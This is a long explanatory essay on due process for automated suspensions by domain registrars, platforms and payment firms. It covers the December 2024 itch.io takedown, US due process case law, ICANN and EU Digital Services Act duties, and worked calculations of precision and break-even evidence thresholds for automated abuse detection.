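# Due process for automated suspensions by registrars, platforms and payment firms

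## What private operators can switch off, and what due process would ask of them

A suspension is any act by which a private company stops a domain name, account, web page or payment from working, whether or not it can be undone later. "Operator" here means a private company that runs a service others depend on and can cut them off from it. Operators include domain registrars, web hosts, online marketplaces, social networks, card processors and banks.

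Large operators receive more complaints and warning signals than their staff can read, so they use automated triage, in which software, often an AI model, sorts the cases and either acts by itself or passes them to a person. Automated triage can stop a phishing site (a page that imitates a bank or a shop to steal passwords) while the theft is still under way. It can also cause wrongful suspensions, which cut off someone who broke no rule or respond far too broadly to a small breach. Governments have long posed the same danger, so the law requires them to follow due process, which means that an official who takes something important from a person must tell the person why and listen to the reply. Private operators are mostly not held to this requirement, although their decisions can also close a business.

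### Who can switch off what

Several companies may be involved when someone visits a website. The browser first looks up the numerical address of the site's machine in the domain name system, where a registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .org. Registrars sell those names to customers and pass the customers' details to the registry. The browser then contacts either the host, which stores the site, or a content delivery network, which keeps copies close to visitors and absorbs attacks on the site. The site may itself be a platform where thousands of people publish under their own accounts. If anything is for sale, a payment firm and a bank move the money.

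| Operator | Narrowest act open to it | Widest act open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Disable one whole domain name | Disable many names at once |
| Registrar | Disable one whole domain name | Disable every name in a customer's account |
| Host | Remove one page or file | Shut down the customer's server |
| Content delivery network | Block one address | Drop the customer, who loses the copies and the protection |
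| Platform | Remove one post or listing | Close the account |
| Payment firm or bank | Hold one sum | Freeze or close the whole account |

The measures in the top two rows are blunt. A registrar stores no web pages, so it cannot remove an individual page. It can only place the domain name on hold, which takes the name off the list that the registry publishes. The server keeps running, but browsers can no longer find it by name. E-mail to addresses at that name also fails, and every subdomain (an address under the main name, such as shop.example.org) stops working.

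Companies further down the chain can act more precisely, though not as precisely as the table suggests. A host that manages a customer's files can delete a single page. A host that only rents out a machine often has to ask the customer to delete the page, and if the customer doesn't respond, the host can only switch off the machine. Platforms can act on a single item. For example, the Video Game History Foundation cites an October 2022 notice by which YouTube took down one video about old Windows 95 games.

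Payment firms don't handle content, but they can affect it indirectly. In 2025 the games marketplace itch.io removed its adult titles from its search index, affecting over 20,000 games, and cited pressure from payment processors, according to ChannelNews' *Mass Game Takedown Sparks Gamer Backlash After Australian Anti-Porn Push*. The marketplace removed the titles itself because it could not risk losing its means of taking payments.

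### Why the acts outrun the courts

Online abuse moves faster than any court. Krebs on Security describes a phisher who registered 17,562 domain names in eight hours, all of them random letters ending in .lol. The same study found that at least 27% of the domains used for phishing were bought in bulk like this. Phishers paid around $4.71 for a name, against an average of $8.62 for harmless ones, according to research that Hogan Lovells (2025) summarised, and operators often took the malicious names down quickly. A phisher who has paid so little for a name and expects to lose it within days will not go to court to defend it. A plaintiff has to file papers, find the defendant and wait for an answer, and by then the phisher is using another name.

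Operators can suspend customers without going to a judge because customers accept terms of service that usually reserve the right to suspend for abuse. Statutes and industry contracts limit that right in places, but by default the operator needs nobody's permission beforehand. A customer who thinks a suspension is wrong has to sue after it has taken effect.

Contracts also determine who is owed notice. ICANN is the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system and contracts with registries and registrars. In February 2026, a committee of its board considered a complaint from a person who had used a domain without being its registered holder and said they had received no notices about it. The committee's recommendation found that staff had rightly closed the complaint (ICANN, 2026). Under the policy on expired registrations, the registrar had to notify only the registered holder. Abuse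 cases run under other rules, but people who depend on a name without holding it are in a similar position. The thousands of sellers on a marketplace have no contract with its registrar, yet a hold on the marketplace's domain name stops their sales too.

### The itch.io shutdown of December 2024

The takedown of itch.io shows how these layers interact when a report goes wrong. The site, which launched in 2013, lets independent developers sell games and had more than 200,000 of them, according to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*. Most of the story comes from its founder, Leaf Corcoran. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) reproduces his account alongside replies from the companies he blamed.

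The dispute began when a user of itch.io made what Corcoran took to be a fan page for *Funko Fusion*, a video game from the toy company Funko, with screenshots and links to the official site. In its statement, which GamingOnLinux (2024) printed in full, Funko described a page "imitating" the game's development website. Funko's contractor BrandShield, which searches the web for misuse of its clients' brands, had found the page with its AI-driven software. BrandShield's chief executive told the Verge that the company's own threat hunters and lawyers decide what to do after the software flags a page. So a person probably did look at this one, but that person worked for the complaining side, and nobody neutral ever decided whether the page was a tribute or an imitation.

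BrandShield then sent reports to the host, Linode, and separately to the registrar, iwantmyname. By Corcoran's account, the reports alleged "fraud and phishing". Brand owners usually send a copyright notice or a cease-and-desist letter, which, as Gizmodo's *Indie Game Platform Itch.io Says Its Domain Was Nuked* points out, would have let the site review and remove the content while staying online. Corcoran suspects that BrandShield chose the more serious charge to force a faster reaction. BrandShield answered that it had reported an infringement and asked only for the removal of one address, and it told Gizmodo that its AI had identified the content correctly. Even if that is right, it does not explain the phishing label, since a page can use someone's trademark without stealing anyone's password. The missing safeguard was evidence for the specific charge. A recipient who asked what the page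 was collecting from visitors, and how, would have quickly learned whether it was phishing.

Corcoran disputed the reports but still removed the page, disabled the user's account and told both companies he had done so. Linode confirmed and closed the case. This part of the process worked because the host passed on the complaint, the customer acted on it, and the host read the reply.

Accounts differ on why Corcoran's reply to the registrar went nowhere. Corcoran says that iwantmyname never responded. According to Slashdot, the registrar's owner later told him that the message had never arrived. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* quotes another statement, apparently from the registrar, that the site came back after the registrant "finally responded to our notice" and took appropriate action, which would mean the customer was slow. Linode's closure of the case days earlier fits Corcoran's version better,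 though that fact also rests on his word. Two safeguards would have made the disagreement harmless. The registrar could have acknowledged each reply, which would have alerted Corcoran that his had gone missing. It could also have opened the reported address before acting, and on Corcoran's timeline it would have found the page gone.

Five or six days after the first reports, Corcoran received an alert that the site was down and found the domain marked "serverHold" in his registrar's control panel. He assumed that nobody had closed the ticket and that an automatic system had disabled the domain after a set number of days. This is a plausible guess, but the registrar's internal process is not public. Published accounts treat the registrar as the party that decided, although "serverHold" denotes a hold by the registry and "clientHold" one by the registrar. Corcoran told the games site Polygon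 that there was no warning before the shutdown. The process lacked a final notice, a person to approve the shutdown, and any comparison between the size of the complaint and the size of the measure. The complaint concerned one page, but the hold disabled the domain for the whole marketplace. Techdirt notes that visitors could still reach the site by typing its numerical address.

Corcoran wrote to the registrar's abuse and support addresses in the middle of the night, got no answer, and turned to social media. He had no urgent channel for appeal at the hour when the system acted. The site was back by 7 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, 9 December, after several hours offline. Developers on the site also lost hours of possible sales, as PC Gamer's *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko* observed, and restoring a domain name does not recover those sales.

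Afterwards, Funko said that it had not asked for the platform to be removed, BrandShield said that the shutdown was the service providers' decision, and the registrar's owner said that it had received no reply. All three statements can be true. The registrar seems to bear the largest share of the fault, because it took the decisive step and had the last chance to check. But a false or careless allegation of phishing also matters a great deal, because a conscientious registrar ought to act fast on reports of phishing.

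### The parts of due process

The safeguards missing that week closely match the elements of due process, which American courts have spelled out in more detail than most. Notice means the person learns of the proposed act in time to respond. Reasons are the rule at stake and the facts that supposedly break it. Evidence means the decision rests on material the person can see and contest. A hearing is a real opportunity to answer, in writing or in speech. An impartial decider has no stake in the result and has not already sided with the accuser. If the decision proves wrong, a remedy restores what the person lost.

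The fullest American version of due process comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments. The Court required something close to a trial before any payment stopped: timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to confront adverse witnesses and argue in person, a lawyer if the recipient wanted one, an impartial decision-maker, and a written decision based only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing. A registrar could not practically do this for each of 17,562 random-letter domains, and courts soon required less in other settings.

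### Weighing how much process is due

The U.S. Supreme Court changed direction in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to tell him it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more information. He disputed one point in writing, the agency confirmed its view, and the payments stopped. Eldridge could still have had a full hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won, but he sued to get the hearing first. Two lower courts agreed with him, and the Supreme Court reversed them.

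Its opinion set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much process a situation requires:

1. the private interest that the official act will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the additional safeguards would cost.

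On the first factor, the Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on poverty, so stopping them by mistake would usually do less harm. On the second, it noted that the decision was based mostly on medical reports, which claimants can answer well enough in writing. On the third, it concluded that a hearing on demand in every case would cost more than it was worth. Due process still required an opportunity to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", but what that meant in practice now varied with the stakes.

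The itch.io hold comes out badly on the same factors. The interest at stake was the income of a marketplace and of everyone who sold there. The risk of error was high, because the registrar had an unproven allegation and, as far as its own records showed, no answer from the accused. The most valuable extra safeguard, a look at the reported page, would have taken a minute. *Mathews* is useful to a designer because it focuses on what the next safeguard would add, rather than on whether a procedure is fair in general. How sure an operator must be before acting is a separate but related calculation.

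The Court relied heavily on the fact that Eldridge would recover every missed payment if he won. That reasoning carries over poorly to a suspended shop, because its customers buy elsewhere and the lost sales do not return. Where nobody will compensate for the loss, more of the protection has to come before the suspension or within hours of it.

### Acting first and hearing promptly

Sometimes waiting for a hearing defeats the purpose of acting. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court let a city seize food that its inspectors judged unfit to eat without first hearing the owner, who could sue afterwards. The Court stated the rule that grew from such cases in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). The government may postpone the hearing in limited cases that demand prompt action, if an important public interest is at stake and there is substantial assurance that the action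 is not baseless.

In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted James Mallen, the president of a small bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the FDIC, which insures bank deposits. The agency suspended him in January without a hearing. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after that, and the agency had scheduled his hearing for 19 days after his request. The Supreme Court unanimously held that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable. To judge a delay, it considered the importance of the private interest and the harm the delay does to it, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the first decision was mistaken.

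Operators that suspend customers before hearing from them could make the same argument, and in phishing cases it is often a good one because victims lose money by the hour. But the assurance in *Mallen* came from a grand jury, an independent body that had already found probable cause, whereas BrandShield was a paid agent of the complainant. The Court also thought the suspension did little further damage to Mallen's reputation because the indictment was already public. A shop whose site is taken down over a phishing allegation has no earlier public finding against it, so the suspension may itself damage its reputation.

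The length of the penalty also matters. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), which the *Mallen* opinion distinguishes, New York's racing authorities had suspended a trainer for 15 days after one of the trainer's horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing but faulted the scheme, because the trainer was as likely as not to serve the whole penalty before the state had to prove anything. In such cases the hearing has to follow "without appreciable delay". Itch.io was offline for hours, so an appeals desk that answers in three working days would have replied only after the outage was over.

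### Borrowing rules that bind only governments

None of these cases binds a registrar, a platform or a bank. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Mathews* that procedural due process constrains "governmental decisions". A private company that closes an account under its own terms is ordinarily not the government, so Corcoran could not have sued iwantmyname for breaching the Fifth Amendment.

Legal scholars have nonetheless drawn on due process to propose rules for private companies. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) dealt with public agencies that used software to make decisions. Citron argued that traditional safeguards fail there because the program in effect makes policy while deciding cases, and often leaves people without proper notice or a record to contest. Automation also strengthens the case for better procedure, since one correction to a program helps everyone later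 subject to its decisions. Rory Van Loo's *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (2021) extended the discussion to private companies. Van Loo described large platforms as private courthouses that settle disputes over speech, commerce and reputation, and argued that lawmakers should set procedural rules for them.

Applying due process to private operators raises real objections. Customers can leave a bad registrar more easily than they can leave a state. Criminals will use any delay that a procedure gives them. Half an hour of a skilled employee's time costs more than the $8.62 that a typical harmless name brings in. The first objection is weak during a suspension, when the customer cannot move the business quickly enough for the choice to help. The other two have more force, but they count against trial-like hearings, which the *Mathews* approach never demanded everywhere. Acknowledging a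 reply, opening a link and sending a warning before the final step are cheap, and software can do much of that work.

The third factor is harder to adapt to private operators. In *Mathews* the costs were public, and the Court weighed them on behalf of taxpayers and other claimants. An operator that does its own weighing will be tempted to treat its payroll as the public interest, and to count the harm to a wrongly suspended customer only so far as that customer might complain or leave. An operator applying the test honestly would weigh the harm to potential phishing victims against the harm to the suspended customer and everyone who depends on that customer, and would give its own expense no special weight.

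Jerry Mashaw's *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* made a more basic criticism of the test soon after the decision, arguing that it stresses technique and neglects values. An operator could satisfy all three factors with a very accurate system that gives no explanations. People who lose their livelihood to an automated decision generally want an explanation even when the decision was correct, and a calculation of error rates does not take that into account.

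## Finding out which rules bind the operator

The constitutional cases do not bind private operators, but contracts and statutes do, and a designer needs to know which of them apply before writing any procedure. Some require the operator to remove or disable something soon after it learns of a problem. Others require process, such as published terms, a statement of reasons or a way to complain. These rules apply unevenly. A European who loses a single post on a large social network has a right to an explanation, an internal appeal and an outside dispute body, while a business that loses its whole domain name has a right to much less, and its registrar may have had a contractual duty to act quickly.

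### The duty to act fast on domain names

For domain names, the main rule about speed is in a contract. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's agreements with registrars, and with the registries that run generic endings such as .com and .org, have required them to act against DNS abuse. ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) defines the term narrowly, as malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. A registrar that holds "actionable evidence", meaning enough information to conclude reasonably that someone is using the name for such abuse, must "promptly" stop or disrupt the abuse, but the contract doesn't specify a number of hours.

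ICANN's definition of DNS abuse does not cover copyright infringement, defamation or counterfeit goods. ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate content, and its board decided in June 2024 that ICANN could not enforce registries' own promises to restrict content either (Laketić, 2025, *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows*). A registrar that suspends a name over a copyright complaint is therefore acting under its own terms or local law, and cannot justify the suspension by its ICANN duty to act on DNS abuse.

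The procedure available to a registrant therefore depends on how the complaint is labelled. If a brand owner objects to a trademark in the domain name itself, ICANN's Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy provides a way to resolve the dispute. If the complaint alleges phishing, the registrar has to act quickly and the registrant has no equivalent procedure. This gives an accuser with a weak trademark case a reason to allege phishing instead, as Corcoran suspected BrandShield of doing.

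The 2024 amendments also require companies to make their abuse contact easy to find and to confirm that they have received a report. Both duties serve the complainant. The best evidence on the registrant's side comes from ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation that interviewed 35 people from registries, registrars, industry associations and civil society groups. One interviewee said that "there's no due process obligation for any registry or registrar" that suspends a name for DNS abuse, and that the contracts do not require a contact for registrants to report mistakes. That is one person's reading, but ICANN's list of the 2024 changes supports it. Nothing on the list protects the registrant, and registrars need not acknowledge a registrant's reply to an accusation.

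Enforcement also favors suspension. Anyone can complain to ICANN that a registrar has ignored actionable evidence, and the registrar then risks a public breach notice or the loss of its contract. Those abuse rules set no matching penalty for suspending an innocent customer, so a registrar that considers only its contractual risk will suspend when in doubt.

Fast suspension protects a phishing site's next visitors, but its other benefits are less clear. INFERMAL, a 2024 study of maliciously registered domains summarised by ICANN, found that fast suspension does little to deter attackers, who hardly considered it when choosing a registrar. Easy automated registration mattered far more, and registrars that offered it had 401% more malicious registrations (about five times as many), other things being equal, though this is a correlation. Extra checks on new customers who want to buy names in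 bulk would affect fewer innocent people than faster suspension would, and they take effect before there is anything to appeal.

A registrar that confirms one abusive domain does not currently have to check the other domains in the same account. A proposal in ICANN's policy process would require it to. The trade publication webhosting.today (2026) reported before ICANN's June meeting in Seville that the proposal was at an early stage and that the meeting would produce no binding rules. Registrars object that the draft does not define a sufficient investigation. Account-wide checks also mean that one mistaken finding could threaten every name the customer owns. Until the proposal becomes policy, a registrar that runs these checks does so by choice and should not tell customers that ICANN requires them.

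### Names outside the ICANN contract

ICANN's abuse clauses do not cover country-code endings such as .uk or .in. The registries for those endings follow national law and their own terms, and many have close ties to their governments. The .io in itch.io is the country code of the British Indian Ocean Territory, so the 2024 duty did not apply to that name and does not explain why the companies involved acted on the phishing report.

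Registry terms often leave wide discretion. Ireland's registry may cancel a name that is "defamatory, racist or contrary to public policy". Denmark's terms are narrower and allow suspension for reasons of security or public interest only if the use is manifestly illegal and the matter cannot wait for a complaints board or a court. ARTICLE 19 found that nearly all the registries it interviewed, whatever domain ending they ran, kept a clause letting them suspend names at their own discretion. A registry may never use the clause, but a customer claiming breach of contract has to overcome it.

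A registrant may have few rules to rely on when a registry disables its domain. In July 2020, three youth organisations in India were campaigning against a change to environmental law when their websites and e-mail stopped working. They suspected a server fault and only later found that the national registry had disabled the domain. Nobody had warned them or given a legal ground. ICANN had no power over the registry, so any remedy lay in Indian law.

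Nordic courts, by contrast, have limited what others can demand of a registry. A Danish court treated the registry as a last resort, so a complainant must first try companies that can act more precisely, such as the host. The Norwegian Supreme Court noted in 2009 that the registry neither monitors websites nor has a mandate to act on those that seem unlawful. These rulings give less protection to a customer whose registry willingly suspends the name under its own terms.

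### Deadlines for platforms

Legislators have set fixed deadlines for platforms to remove some kinds of content. The US Take It Down Act allows 48 hours for removing intimate images published without the subject's consent. Italy expects providers to block pirate broadcasts within 30 minutes. India shortened its general takedown deadline in 2026, so an operator with Indian users cannot rely on an older compliance manual. Deadlines this short leave little or no time to hear the person who posted the material, so an operator subject to them should plan to hold a hearing after the removal. It should do this even where no statute requires it, because the deadline protects only the person who complained.

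The EU has a softer speed rule for hosts and also requires some process. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries, a host is not liable for what its customers store as long as it does not know that the material is illegal. Once it knows, it keeps that protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access. A complaint counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint about a page that asks visitors for their bank password easily meets that test. A complaint that a video game fan page infringes a trademark usually does not, so a European host that received a complaint like BrandShield's would have kept its protection while it asked questions.

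### How duties grow under the DSA

The DSA is the most complete set of process rules for private operators. It dates from October 2022 and is in force (EUR-Lex, 2026). It covers customers established or located in the EU even if the company is elsewhere, so a registrar in Arizona must follow it for customers in Portugal. The act sorts services by technical function and adds duties with each successive category (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022).

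A "mere conduit" carries information or provides access to a network. Content delivery networks count as caching services. A hosting service stores information at the customer's request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. Very large platforms have additional duties, mainly concerning audits and risk.

Every intermediary, however small, must give customers a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools. Under Article 14 of the DSA, its terms must also explain what restrictions it imposes and how it applies them, including any algorithmic decision-making and human review. When enforcing those terms, it must act "in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to the customer's fundamental rights. This requirement is the closest the DSA comes to a general guarantee of fairness, and it covers automated triage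 as much as decisions by staff.

Intermediaries must also publish a yearly report on their moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The Digital Services Act exempts micro and small enterprises, which a 2003 EU recommendation defines as having fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or balance sheet. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* dates the duty from 17 February 2024 but describes it as covering all providers. A standard template has applied since July 2025, and the first reports using it appeared in February 2026.

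Hosts must also provide a way for anyone to report illegal content. If they restrict a customer's content, account or payments for illegality or a breach of terms, they must send the customer a statement of reasons no later than when the restriction takes effect. Small hosts are not exempt. A host need not send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the customer, if the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (in practice spam), or if it is carrying out an official order, for which separate notice rules apply.

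Platforms must also offer a free internal complaints system, and their users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. Micro and small platforms are exempt from both rules unless the Commission has designated them as very large. Under the DSA, a marketplace with 30 employees may therefore close a seller's account without offering an appeal, but as a host it must still explain why.

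### Whether registrars are really "mere conduits"

Registrars usually fall in the DSA's lowest tier of obligations. The articles do not name them in this connection, but Recital 29, part of the explanatory preamble, lists registries and registrars among the usual examples of mere conduits. Under the same recital, a service's class depends on its technical functions and needs a case-by-case assessment.

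Laketić regards the point as unsettled. Recital 29 gives guidance on how to classify domain name services, so Laketić goes too far in arguing that the regulation gives none. Laketić also notes that the EU's Court of Justice often uses recitals to resolve doubts about the articles, which makes the recital's list more important. The objection still has some merit, because the article that defines a mere conduit covers transmitting information or providing access to a network. A registrar does neither in any ordinary sense. It enters a name in a register, and no web page passes through its systems.

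A court might treat registration as hosting rather than as a mere conduit service, because it involves storing a little information for the customer. Registrants would then gain a right to reasons. A court might also find that registration is not an intermediary service at all, in which case the DSA would not apply and registrants would lose even the protections of Article 14. The mere-conduit reading would give registrants an intermediate level of protection, and the preamble supports it, so it is the sensible working assumption.

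The more common, practical difficulty is that many registrars also sell web hosting, and the DSA applies separate rules to each service. Such a company must give the customer a statement of reasons if it deletes a page from its own servers, but not if it puts the customer's domain on hold over the same page, because the mere-conduit rules apply to the hold. The customer sees one company switching off one website and will not know which rules apply. The company would do better to give reasons in both cases, since it already has the template and the hold does more damage.

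### What the holder of a domain can claim

Under the DSA, if a large European marketplace removes a seller's listing as a suspected fake, it must tell the seller why and give them at least six months to complain. It may not decide the complaint by automated means alone, and the seller can also go to an outside body. If a registrar instead puts the marketplace's domain on hold because of the same listing, every seller goes offline, and the DSA gives the marketplace none of these rights against the registrar.

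The registrant can still use the contact point, read the terms, and argue that closing a whole marketplace over one listing was disproportionate under Article 14. But that article concerns restrictions on information that customers provide to the service, and the registrar could reply that the listing was never on its systems. Even if the registrant is right on the law, it is hard to prove that a decision was disproportionate without knowing the reasons for it.

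A registrant may learn more about a suspension when a public authority orders it than when an automatic hold causes it. The DSA requires any intermediary that receives an order against illegal content to tell the customer about it, normally by the time it complies, and to pass on the reasons and possible remedies. Criminal procedure can delay that notice. Other EU laws, including a 2017 regulation on consumer protection and the 2023 regulation on crypto-assets, let authorities order a domain's deletion. ARTICLE 19 objects that neither regulation explicitly requires the authority to weigh proportionality in the individual case or gives registries a way to appeal. Still, an order comes from an identifiable authority that the registrant can challenge in court, which is more than an automatic hold offers.

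The preamble to the DSA advises sending requests to the company with the technical ability to act against the specific item, to avoid affecting lawful content. Unlike a host, a mere conduit also keeps its protection from liability if it leaves a site up after a complaint. The EU rules therefore put little pressure on registrars to suspend anyone. They give registrars few duties on the assumption that registrars would rarely judge websites, so their customers would rarely need reasons. That assumption failed when ICANN's contract required registrars to judge phishing reports and act on them. Each set of rules is defensible by itself, but together they require registrars to suspend customers without giving those customers a right to an explanation.

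Some scholars would close the gap by no longer having registrars judge websites. Laketić argues that domain name companies should only keep the system technically stable, because they can only remove whole names and the content stays reachable by other routes. This argument is persuasive for speech and copyright but weak for phishing, where the name is often the instrument of the fraud because victims trust a page whose address resembles their bank's. ARTICLE 19 proposes a middle course, in which ICANN would require registrars and generic registries to provide a way to contest a suspension. This would fit the existing system well, because ICANN could enforce the duty through the same contract that now requires fast action.

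### The position in the United States

An American customer of an American operator has fewer legal protections. Neither the First Amendment nor the Fifth gives the customer a claim against a private company, so the main claim is under a contract that the operator wrote. Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, also protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users publish and over their good-faith removal of material they find objectionable. It does not protect them from federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

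American law leaves most of the choice between speed and process to the company. Where Congress has stepped in, as with the Take It Down Act, it has added a deadline. A platform that operates in both Europe and the United States owes a user in Lyon reasons and an appeal when it deletes a post, while what a user in Ohio gets depends on the platform's policy. Using one procedure for everyone takes more staff time, but the operator doesn't have to determine where each user lives.

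### Banks, payment firms and platform work

The DSA covers only intermediary services, so it does not apply to a bank that closes a current account or a card processor that drops a shop. It does apply to a marketplace that withholds a seller's earnings because of a listing, since the marketplace is a host and must give the seller a statement of reasons for restricting payments.

Account closures fall under the account contract and under banking and payments law, which now differs between the UK and the EU. A designer should take the notice period and its exceptions from the law of the country where the customer holds the account. A notice period protects a customer against closure but does little against a freeze, which takes effect at once. Money laundering laws can forbid a bank from telling a customer that it suspects them, so the bank may have a legal reason for a silence that would be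 a clear failing in a registrar or a host.

Couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app can lose their income when the company closes their account. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers such automated decisions, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, so a delivery company active in several member states has to check each one's statute and whether it is in force. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately limits decisions made by software alone.

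### Duties by type of operator

The table gives the position for customers in the EU, unless it names another country.

| Operator | Duty to act fast | Duty to explain to the customer | Duty to offer an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar, or registry of a generic ending | "Promptly", on actionable evidence of DNS abuse (ICANN contract, worldwide) | Published terms and a contact point; no individual reasons unless an authority ordered the act | None |
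| Registry of a country-code ending | Set by national law and the registry's own terms | Same as for a registrar | Only if national law or the registry's terms provide one |
| Content delivery network | Must drop its copies on learning that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered removal | Same as for a registrar | None |
| Host | Expeditiously, once it knows of illegal content | Statement of reasons | None |
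| Micro or small platform | As for a host; 48 hours for intimate images in the US | Statement of reasons | None |
| Larger platform | As for a host; 48 hours for intimate images in the US | Statement of reasons | Internal complaint and outside dispute body |
| Bank or payment firm | Set by banking, payments and anti-crime law | Set by payments law and the contract; sometimes the law forbids it | Set by national law |
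| Company that assigns work through an app | None specific to this group | Set by national law under the Platform Work Directive | Set by national law under the Platform Work Directive |

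## Setting how sure the system must be before it acts

The rules that push operators to act quickly do not put a number on how sure they must be. A person handling one complaint can use judgment to apply a standard such as ICANN's "actionable evidence" or the DSA's diligent host, but software needs a numerical evidence threshold, which is how probable abuse must be before the operator may act. A designer who simply picks 90% can go wrong because the model's 90% may not mean that nine in ten such names are abusive, and because the right threshold may differ between customers.

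### What a flag is worth

A hypothetical registrar has 2,000,000 domain names, of which 2,000 are abusive. Its model catches 95% of the abusive names and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones (its false positive rate). One scan therefore flags 1,900 abusive names and 1,998 innocent ones, so the model's precision, the share of flagged names that are abusive, is 49%. If the registrar automatically suspended every flagged name, it would suspend more innocent names than abusive ones.

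The model performs this badly because abuse is rare. The base rate, meaning the share of abuse among all the names examined, is one in a thousand, so innocent names outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1. The model is 950 times as likely to flag an abusive name as an innocent one (95% divided by 0.1%). Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 950 gives odds of 950 to 999 that a flagged name is abusive, slightly worse than even. Catching every abusive name instead of 95% of them would raise precision only to 50%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 200 wrong flags and raise precision to 90%. A registrar choosing a detection product should therefore care far more about the false positive rate than about the catch rate. Making the same model stricter can lower the false positive rate, but the model will usually miss more abuse as well.

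The 1,998 wrong flags come from a single scan. If the registrar scanned daily and the errors fell on different names each time, the system would flag about 59,000 innocent customers within a month. The total would be lower because a model tends to wrongly flag the same names repeatedly. A buyer can't interpret a vendor's error rate without knowing whether it applies per name, per scan or per report.

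The same flag is also more likely to be correct on some names than on others. Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies how criminals use domain names, found that by May 2026 security companies had blocklisted 10% of all generic names created in 2025. Browsers and e-mail providers use blocklists to keep their users away from dangerous addresses. That 10% is a hundred times the invented registrar's base rate of 0.1%, but the two figures are consistent. The 0.1% covers every name the registrar manages, including those that honest customers have renewed for years, while criminals rarely renew.

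Suppose that 1,800 of the invented registrar's 2,000 abusive names are among its 100,000 newest. The same model's flags would then be right 95% of the time for those newest names but only 9% of the time for older ones. An older name is also more likely to have a working business behind it. Splitting the figures by age takes almost no effort and would spare most of the innocent customers, though criminals can exploit the split. Some leave their names idle for months because blocklists are stricter about new ones, and Interisle counted 2.32 million names created in 2024 that first appeared on a blocklist between June and December 2025.

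Base rates also differ between companies. Of the names created in 2025, 87.6% at the registrar NiceNIC ended up on blocklists, compared with 3.0% at the registrars Tucows owns. If the blocklists are right, suspending these names at random would be correct nearly nine times in ten at NiceNIC but only three times in 100 at Tucows. This makes operators' own success figures hard to compare. NiceNIC (2026) reported that it paused 4,580 domains in June 2026 and restored 133 of them, or 2.9%. Such a low rate could reflect careful work, but a registrar with that mix of customers could reach it with hardly any. Some of the restored names belonged to people who had repaired a hacked site, so a restoration does not always mean that the pause was a mistake.

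### The break-even probability

A precision of 49% sounds too low to act on, but that depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let V be the harm that acting now prevents if the name is abusive, W the harm of suspending it if it is innocent, and p the probability that it is abusive. Acting at once prevents an expected harm of p × V and causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × W. It is worthwhile when the harm prevented is larger:

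p × V > (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to p > W / (V + W).

The odds of abuse must exceed W divided by V, where W is the damage a wrongful suspension does and V is the damage a prompt suspension prevents. If W is four times V, the odds must be better than 4 to 1, a probability above 80%. Courts applying the *Mathews* test weigh the same things in words, while using the formula requires the operator to write down its estimates.

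The cost of a wrongful suspension depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose a correct suspension prevents $2,000 in harm. A small site that loses $100 an hour and waits 72 hours for the registrar to restore it loses $7,200, so the system should be at least 78% sure before suspending it (7,200 / (7,200 + 2,000)). If the registrar restores the site in 4 hours, the loss is $400 and the threshold drops to 17%. A shop that loses $5,000 an hour loses $20,000 in 4 hours, which puts its threshold at 91%.

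| Customer's loss | Restored in 1 hour | In 4 hours | In 24 hours | In 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 an hour | 5% | 17% | 55% | 78% |
| $5,000 an hour | 71% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

Faster correction justifies acting on weaker evidence. Suppose the invented registrar suspends all 3,898 flagged names and every innocent one is a small site. The suspensions prevent $3.8 million of harm. They cost innocent customers $14.4 million if restoration takes 72 hours, but only $0.8 million if it takes 4 hours. Faster restoration therefore makes the policy do more good than harm, without any improvement in the model.

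The formula can also give the longest outage that the evidence justifies. At a precision of 49%, the registrar may suspend the small site only if it can undo a mistake within 19 hours. For the shop, the limit is 23 minutes. Few registrars could promise that, so a flag from this model is not enough to suspend the shop.

V is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm prevented by acting now rather than after a further check, not the harm the criminal has already done. If the abuse has stopped, V is zero and the threshold is 100%. By Corcoran's account, the reported page on itch.io was gone days before the hold. If so, the hold had nothing left to prevent, and even complete confidence in the original report could not have justified suspending the domain.

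### How quickly phishing does its damage

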